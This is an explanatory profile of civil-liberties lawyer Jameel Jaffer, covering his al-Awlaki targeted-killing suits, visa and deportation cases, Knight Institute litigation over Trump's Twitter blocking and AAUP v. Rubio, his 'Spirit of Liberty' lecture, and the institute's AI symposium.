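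The government had substantial evidence against al-Awlaki. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner with 289 passengers near Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, told the FBI that al-Awlaki had approved the attack and instructed him to carry it out over American soil. But prosecutors did not publish the detailed account until 2012, and the government never publicly charged al-Awlaki with a crime.

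Jaffer argued for al-Awlaki's father on 8 November 2010. According to ABC News, he said the government was claiming "unreviewable authority" to order any citizen's assassination, and the government's lawyer, Douglas Letter, called this "absurd". Judge John Bates was sceptical of Jaffer's side. The Investigative Project on Terrorism, a research group hostile to the suit, reported that Bates asked why he shouldn't conclude from al-Awlaki's statements that al-Awlaki did not want the case brought. In a video that May, al-Awlaki had said he would never surrender.

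Some of the objections came from the human rights movement. Karima Bennoune, a law professor on CCR's board, objected to CCR representing al-Awlaki's interests at all because, unlike a prisoner, he was still free to incite murder. She also thought CCR had helped to mystify him by describing him only as a cleric or a citizen. But she opposed the government's "death lists" too. Chesney (2010) publicised her criticism of CCR in *Dissent from a CCR Board Member Regarding the al-Aulaki Suit*. Women Living Under Muslim Laws, an international network, shared her concern about how CCR described him but opposed the killing order.

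Judge Bates dismissed *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* on 7 December 2010. He wondered why the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but not, by its own account, to kill him. But he held that al-Awlaki's father had no standing to assert his son's rights. He also held that the case raised a political question, which courts can't decide, because he would have had to judge how dangerous al-Awlaki was, how closely his group was tied to al-Qaeda and whether anything short of killing him would work. He called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling".

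*The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (Opinio Juris, 2010) argued that, despite his denials, Bates had given Obama unreviewable power over any citizen whose targeting stayed secret. Al-Awlaki, unlike a secret target, at least knew that he might need to surrender. A reader objected that Bates had discussed surrender only in connection with standing. The correction is fair, but the political question ruling would still have blocked a secret target's suit.

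Nasser al-Awlaki did not appeal. On 30 September 2011, an American drone strike in Yemen killed his son Anwar and Samir Khan, another US citizen, who was in the same vehicle. Two weeks later, a strike aimed at someone else hit an open-air café and killed at least seven people, including Anwar's son Abdulrahman, a 16-year-old high school student born in Denver.

The families sued four senior officials for damages in July 2012. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU and Pardiss Kebriaei of CCR argued the case, and Jaffer was on the legal team. The officials again argued that the case raised a political question, and they also claimed immunity. Attorney General Eric Holder had told Congress that al-Awlaki was still plotting attacks when he died and that capturing him had not been feasible.

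Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed the suit on 4 April 2014 in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), but for different reasons than Bates had given. She held that the power to wage war did not give the government "carte blanche" to kill a citizen without any judicial review. She also found that the complaint stated a plausible claim that the government had denied al-Awlaki due process. The claims for Khan and Abdulrahman failed because they alleged only carelessness towards bystanders.

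Al-Awlaki's claim failed because no statute let his family seek damages. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court had allowed some people to sue federal officials directly under the Constitution. Judges will not extend that right to new kinds of cases if "special factors" give them reason to hesitate, and Collyer found several, including national security and foreign policy. She therefore did not rule on the officials' claim of immunity. In 2011, an appeals court had relied on both immunity and special factors to reject *Ali v. Rumsfeld*, an ACLU suit by former prisoners in Iraq and Afghanistan.

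The family decided not to appeal this time either. Jaffer told the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review that failing to change their minds was probably his "biggest failure as a lawyer", worse than failing to persuade the judge. He thought the government's position "can't possibly be right" and that a higher court might have agreed. He also said he had found it very hard to stand up in court for someone the government described as the next bin Laden.

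An appeal would probably have failed, because Collyer relied on the appeals court's own precedents. The Supreme Court has since made suits like this one even harder to bring. But a higher court might at least have rejected Bates's view that such killings were not for judges to review.

### Scholars refused visas

Jaffer had more success in cases about foreign scholars whom the government kept out of the country. In 2004 it revoked the visa of Tariq Ramadan, a Swiss scholar of Islam who was about to start teaching at the University of Notre Dame. Courts normally refuse to review a decision to deny a visa to someone abroad. The ACLU therefore sued in 2006 on behalf of American groups that wanted to hear him, including the American Academy of Religion. The Supreme Court had recognised in 1972 that such listeners have First Amendment interests, though the government needs only a legitimate and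 honest reason to override them.

The government first suggested that Ramadan had endorsed terrorism. It later dropped that explanation and relied on about $1,300 he had given to a Swiss charity that it accused of funding Hamas. Jaffer argued the appeal. In July 2009 the Second Circuit held that officials should have given Ramadan a chance to show that he hadn't known about any such funding.

In January 2010, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton lifted the bans on Ramadan and on Adam Habib, a South African political scientist in a parallel ACLU case. But the courts had not ruled that the government may never exclude people for their views. Jaffer's institute took up that issue again in 2025, in a suit over noncitizens' speech.

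### Did the courts abandon their role?

In *See No Evil*, published in *The Nation* on 9 September 2026, Jaffer (2026) accused the courts of "judicial abdication". He began with three men who had each won $14 million from a jury over their abuse at Abu Ghraib. A federal appeals court had thrown out the verdict that August, after the Supreme Court overturned the precedent behind it. He argued that judges had expanded threshold doctrines until such cases were almost certain to be dismissed, and that no senior official had been held liable for torture, mass surveillance or unlawful killing. He saw the effects in the government's treatment of migrants and its air strikes on suspected drug boats.

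Bates had already argued for deference, writing that judges lack military knowledge and sit far from the fighting, whereas the president and Congress answer to the voters. Collyer added that officials who feared paying damages might hesitate to act. These are good reasons for judges to avoid ruling on a strike before it happens. They are weaker afterwards, and voters can't do much about a policy the government refuses to acknowledge. Holder said the administration had briefed the congressional oversight committees about al-Awlaki, but Jaffer thought Congress had failed as badly as the courts.

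The Guantánamo cases are the main evidence against his argument. Between 2004 and 2008 the Supreme Court repeatedly ruled against the government over wartime detention, and in *Boumediene v. Bush* it held that prisoners at Guantánamo had a constitutional right to challenge their imprisonment. Bates said those cases were different because the Constitution expressly gives judges a role in reviewing detention. Jaffer called the rulings "outliers" in his essay, and had told German that the justices were mainly defending their own power against the other branches.

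Recent scholarship largely supports him. Sinnar (2025), in *The Supreme Court & the Unaccountable Racialized Security State*, found that trial judges granted three-quarters of the Guantánamo petitions they heard in the year after *Boumediene*, before the appeals court in Washington made it far harder to win. Her claim that the appeals court reversed every victory goes too far, since Lakhdar Boumediene himself won his petition in November 2008 and was free the following May.

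Sinnar also showed that plaintiffs who get past the threshold often still lose. When the Supreme Court decides a national security case on the merits, it may apply a lenient test or accept the government's account of the facts. In 2010 it upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, and in 2018 it upheld Donald Trump's travel ban. If courts had reached the merits in the cases Jaffer lost, they might have ruled in some of them that the government had acted lawfully.

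Jaffer has sometimes made the record sound bleaker than it was. In 2016 he told NPR, in an interview carried by Delaware Public Media, that the few rulings on the legality of torture, surveillance and targeted killing all came from trial courts. But his own team had won a ruling on the legality of surveillance from an appeals court in 2015.

His suits for records under FOIA fared better, mainly because being refused records is enough of an injury to sue over, so standing is rarely in doubt. Congress has told judges to check whether documents are properly classified, which leaves the government little room to argue that the issue is a political question courts can't decide. The defendant is also an agency, so officials' immunity isn't an issue. Because of secrecy, a court may still let the agency withhold a few paragraphs, but it doesn't have to dismiss the whole case.

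In the spring of 2014, seventeen days after Collyer dismissed the al-Awlaki family's suit, the Second Circuit ordered the government to release its legal memo on killing al-Awlaki. The memo became public in June, after the family's time to appeal had run out.

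## What has he built at the Knight Institute, and what does he do now?

In 2016 Jaffer left the ACLU to run the new Knight Institute. That May, Lee Bollinger, a First Amendment scholar and then Columbia's president, and Alberto Ibargüen, the head of the Knight Foundation, had announced the institute, which was meant to defend free speech in the digital age. Columbia and the foundation each promised $5 million for running costs and $25 million for an endowment, $60 million in all.

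Newspapers had paid for many of the lawsuits that shaped American press law, but by 2016 they had much less money. In a Knight Foundation poll that year, leading editors said the news industry was less able to pursue free speech cases than it had been a decade earlier, according to *Reimagining the First Amendment in the Digital Age* by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that was one of the institute's first funders. Some people also worried that First Amendment law was falling behind social media.

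Much of the agenda was familiar to Jaffer, since it included surveillance and government secrecy. The chance to set a new organisation's direction was probably much of what attracted him. Alex Abdo, who had argued the call-records appeal, also moved from the ACLU and became the institute's litigation director. In an early statement, quoted in Columbia University's *Knight Institute at Columbia Works to Protect Free Speech*, Jaffer said the institute's mandate had seemed important six months earlier, but "today it could hardly be more urgent".

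By 2021 the institute had 25 staff. Bollinger still chairs its board. Vanita Gupta, a former senior Justice Department official, and Karen Kaiser, a former general counsel of the Associated Press, joined in September 2026, bringing the board to nine members (Knight Institute, 2026). Five of the nine hold or have held senior posts at Columbia, which is awkward when the institute criticises the university.

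The institute's lawyers bring cases, while its researchers commission scholars to work on questions the courts haven't settled. The two groups sometimes work on the same problem. In May 2025, while the Trump administration was using research grants to pressure universities, the institute brought scholars and litigators together to discuss when the government may attach speech conditions to its funding. A newer project, described in the institute's *Reconstructing Free Expression*, is meant to produce a blueprint for reforming the laws and institutions that protect public debate.

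### Trump's Twitter account

In its best-known early case, the institute sued Donald Trump in July 2017 on behalf of itself and seven people he had blocked on Twitter after they criticised him. They could no longer see his tweets while logged in or reply to them directly. Katherine Fallow argued the case in the trial court, and Jaffer argued the appeal.

They relied on the public forum doctrine, which bars the government from excluding people for their views when it opens a space for speech. They argued that the replies beneath Trump's tweets were a forum under government control because he ran the account as a tool of his office, announcing policies and appointments there with help from his staff. They didn't claim that all of Twitter was a public forum, or that Trump had to read anyone's replies.

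The Justice Department answered that Trump had opened the account as a private citizen in 2009 and that any Twitter user could block people. It also argued that the account was a platform for the government's own speech, which the doctrine doesn't cover. It did not dispute that he had blocked the seven for criticising him.

Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled against Trump in May 2018, and he unblocked the seven plaintiffs. A unanimous Second Circuit panel agreed in July 2019. The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2020, but Judge Michael Park dissented, joined by Judge Richard Sullivan. Park thought Trump used no government power when he blocked people from a personal account. He also warned that officials would be unable to stop trolls and harassers from overrunning their pages, which could leave less room for speech.

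The Supreme Court never decided who was right. In January 2021, Trump left office and Twitter banned him. On 5 April, the justices set aside the Second Circuit's ruling and ordered that court to dismiss the case as moot, because there was no longer a live dispute. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that it was odd to call an account a government forum when a private company could remove it at will.

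The Court set its own test in *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a case about a Michigan city manager's Facebook page. Under that test, an official who blocks someone acts for the government only if he has actual authority to speak for it on the matter and claims to be using that authority in his posts. The Second Circuit had looked mainly at how Trump presented and used his account. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for a unanimous Court that an official appearance can't make up for a lack of authority.

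According to Jaffer's Knight Institute biography, the institute has won "important precedents" on officials' social media accounts. The Trump ruling isn't a binding precedent, because the Supreme Court set it aside. A better example is *Davison v. Randall*, in which Fallow persuaded another appeals court in January 2019 that a county official in Virginia had violated the First Amendment by banning a critic from her Facebook page. The Supreme Court did not set that ruling aside, though judges must now apply the *Lindke* test first. Trump might well have lost under that test too, since a president plainly has authority to speak for the government.

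### Secrecy and visas

Other early cases went less well. In 2019 the institute and the ACLU filed *Edgar v. Haines*, a challenge to prepublication review, which requires former intelligence and military employees to submit their writing to the government before they publish it. Five former employees argued that the rules were vague and let officials censor critics. The government replied that review protected secrets and that employees had agreed to it. In 2021 an appeals court accepted that the five had standing to sue, which many of Jaffer's ACLU clients had failed to establish, but it ruled for the government. It relied on a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court had enforced a former CIA officer's agreement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the five's appeal in 2022.

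In *Doc Society v. Blinken*, also filed in 2019, two documentary film organisations challenged a rule that made nearly all visa applicants list the social media accounts they had used in the previous five years. They said foreign film-makers were censoring themselves or staying away. The government said it needed the information to check applicants' identities and find security threats. A trial judge in Washington dismissed the suit in 2023, deferring to the government's broad power over who may enter the country, and the organisations appealed.

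The institute had more success with the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Since 2016, agencies have been unable to withhold documents more than 25 years old as confidential deliberations, so in 2019 the institute sued on behalf of scholars who wanted OLC opinions of that age. The scholars obtained lists of the office's unclassified opinions from 1945 to early 1994, which let people request specific ones. A broader suit argued that the OLC must publish its binding opinions without waiting for a request. In 2020 Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a Supreme Court justice, let that suit proceed only for opinions that settle disputes between agencies.

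### Deporting students and scholars for their speech

On 25 March 2025 the institute sued over the arrests of foreign students and academics who had supported the Palestinian cause. Its clients in *AAUP v. Rubio* are the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its campus chapters and the Middle East Studies Association. Jaffer is one of the lawyers, though his colleague Ramya Krishnan is listed first.

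The government denied that it had a policy of deporting people for their views. Its lawyers said the plaintiffs had cobbled one together from public statements, two executive orders and a handful of cases, according to The Harvard Crimson's *In Court Filing, Trump Administration Blasts AAUP Lawsuit Against Immigration Orders*. They also argued that the First Amendment does not protect noncitizens as fully as citizens. Secretary of State Marco Rubio relied on a clause in immigration law that allows deportation when a person's presence could seriously harm foreign policy.

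Judge William Young held a nine-day trial in Boston in July 2025. The AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) recounts the evidence of how officials had chosen people. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security started with lists of suspected protesters, including more than 5,000 names from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers antisemitic or anti-Israel. They wrote reports on about 200 of them. The official who decided which cases to send to the State Department approved every one that reached him.

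One of the people they investigated was Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article criticising its president. A State Department memo recommended revoking her visa while acknowledging that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or support for terrorism. John Armstrong, the official who approved it, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin.

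On 30 September Young ruled that noncitizens lawfully in the country have "the same free speech rights as the rest of us". He found that the government had singled out a few people to frighten others into silence. The government had argued that being in the country is a privilege for immigrants. The Free Speech Center's *AAUP v. Rubio* quotes Young's reply that they are "our guests", but that how Americans treat guests helps define the country.

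On 22 January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but he did not grant the injunction the plaintiffs wanted. They say they still need one because the government denies that the policy exists, and so could continue it without admitting that it was disobeying him. Young also added a "sanction" that the plaintiffs hadn't requested and don't defend. Under it, courts would presume retaliation if the government changed the immigration status of someone who had belonged to either association during the case. The appeals court suspended the sanction in April.

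Both sides appealed. The government argues that the professors lack standing because their fears are not "certainly impending" injuries, relying on *Clapper v. Amnesty*, the 2013 case that Jaffer lost. The plaintiffs reply that a substantial risk of enforcement is enough under a later Supreme Court decision. Their facts are also much stronger than Amnesty's because this policy was not secret. Trump publicly called one student's detention "the first arrest of many to come". Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University, testified that she had cancelled trips abroad and stopped signing open letters and attending protests.

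The government also argues that immigration law bars such suits from ordinary trial courts. In January 2026, an appeals panel accepted a version of that argument in the case of Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia graduate the government was trying to deport. The panel ruled 2–1 that he had to go through the immigration courts first, First Amendment Watch reported. But Khalil was fighting his own deportation, while the associations are challenging a general policy and cannot themselves be deported.

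The harder question may be how far the First Amendment limits deportation. In *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), the Supreme Court let the government deport former members of the Communist Party. Young thought the new policy went beyond that precedent because Congress had not found that the protesters belonged to a group threatening violent revolution. Higher courts may give the president more discretion where foreign policy is involved.

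The government filed its last brief on 29 October 2026, and the appeals court has not yet set a date for argument (Knight Institute, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*). In August another federal judge, Noël Wise, ruled against deporting foreign students for their speech (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The institute has used the trial evidence to support Khalil in a separate appeal against his deportation.

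### Technology researchers and the press

The administration has also used immigration law against foreigners who study social media. It says this policy fights the "censorship" of Americans online, and it has reportedly applied it to people it considers complicit. The institute and the legal group Protect Democracy sued on 9 March 2026 on behalf of an association of researchers, some of whom had cut back their work or withdrawn from public debate. A judge in Washington suspended the policy on 14 July while the case continues, and on 4 November confirmed, at the researchers' request, that the suspension covered a disputed paragraph. These developments appear in the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

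In press cases, the institute has mostly supported other organisations' suits with amicus briefs, written arguments from someone who is not a party. It filed three for the Associated Press, which the White House excluded in 2025 for refusing to adopt the name "Gulf of America", and supported *The New York Times*' challenge to restrictions at the Pentagon. On 21 September 2026, CNN, MS NOW and Politico sued after the White House banned them and confiscated their reporters' passes. In a Knight Institute announcement that day, Jaffer called the ban "a flagrant violation of the First Amendment" and promised the institute's support.

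In the Associated Press case, the government argued that a president may choose which journalists to invite into his office or onto his plane. An appeals panel largely accepted this in June 2025 when it let the government keep excluding the AP from such places during the appeal. The argument is weaker when officials take away a reporter's access to the whole White House, since many more journalists normally have that access.

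### "The Spirit of Liberty"

Six days after Young's remedy order, Jaffer gave a lecture at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, which Just Security published as *The Spirit of Liberty* (2026). The title comes from a 1944 speech in which the American judge Learned Hand said that no court can save liberty once it has died in people's hearts. Jaffer asked why law firms, universities and media companies with strong constitutional rights had given in to Trump instead of using those rights. ABC had paid $15 million, CBS $16 million and Meta $25 million to settle lawsuits he considered feeble.

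Jaffer addressed four reasons for settling. One was that some leaders doubted they could win. He replied that the law firms that sued had won quickly, and that Harvard had won its case over frozen grants. He also cited *The New York Times*, which defeated a suit by Trump over its reporting on his taxes. That example doesn't fit well, because the newspaper won in 2023, when Trump was out of office and couldn't use the government against it.

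The better reason for settling is that winning one case may not be enough. A government that loses over research grants can still refuse visas, open investigations or block a merger. Jaffer accepted that litigation was "risky, costly, and insufficient", but thought settlements were worse because Trump did not honour them and treated each concession as a sign of weakness. Harvard's experience supports both sides, since it won in court but the administration appealed and kept up the pressure. A university president who has to pay laboratory staff next month may also reasonably prefer money now to a judgment that could take years to become final.

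Other leaders partly agreed with the administration, especially about diversity programmes or the campus protests. Jaffer thought the administration had used their complaints to justify a much broader attack. The rest hoped somebody else would fight. "Courage is a public good, and so it's undersupplied", Jaffer said. He found more courage in people with less power, such as Bernhard Nickel, a German philosopher at Harvard who had stopped attending protests but still testified against the government in the AAUP case.

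In the lecture, Jaffer named Columbia, "I'm sorry to say", among universities that had agreed to curtail academic freedom and suppress protests. He also said that universities had mainly left others to defend their students, which he called a "permanent stain" on American higher education. In July 2025 Columbia had agreed to pay more than $220 million to settle federal investigations and recover most of its frozen research grants. The agreement stated that the government could not dictate Columbia's hiring, its admissions decisions or the content of academic speech. But the institute warned of "far-reaching implications for free speech and academic freedom at Columbia", according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *After the encampments, threats to student journalism at Columbia persist*.

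He said so despite his position at Columbia. During the 2024 campus protests, the institute needed a new venue for a symposium. Jaffer said on a Knight Institute podcast that cancelling would have been "a betrayal of our mission", and the organisers added a session on the crisis at Columbia.

### Research on artificial intelligence

The institute also studies how artificial intelligence may affect free speech and self-government. It held a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms on 10 and 11 April 2025 and published a related series of essays. The best known is "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and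 misuse, and they oppose policies that would confine powerful AI to a few companies.

The essay directly challenges people who expect AI to escape human control, and its forecast remains disputed. Publishing it doesn't commit Jaffer to its conclusions. His own work on technology has mostly been about the power governments and companies have over speech, as in the Twitter case and the researchers' suit.

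### His current posts

Jaffer still leads the institute, whose website listed him as executive director in late November 2026. He also teaches at Columbia and is an executive editor of Just Security, an online journal about national security law. He received the Bicentennial Medal from Williams College in 2025 and the George Barrett Award in 2026.
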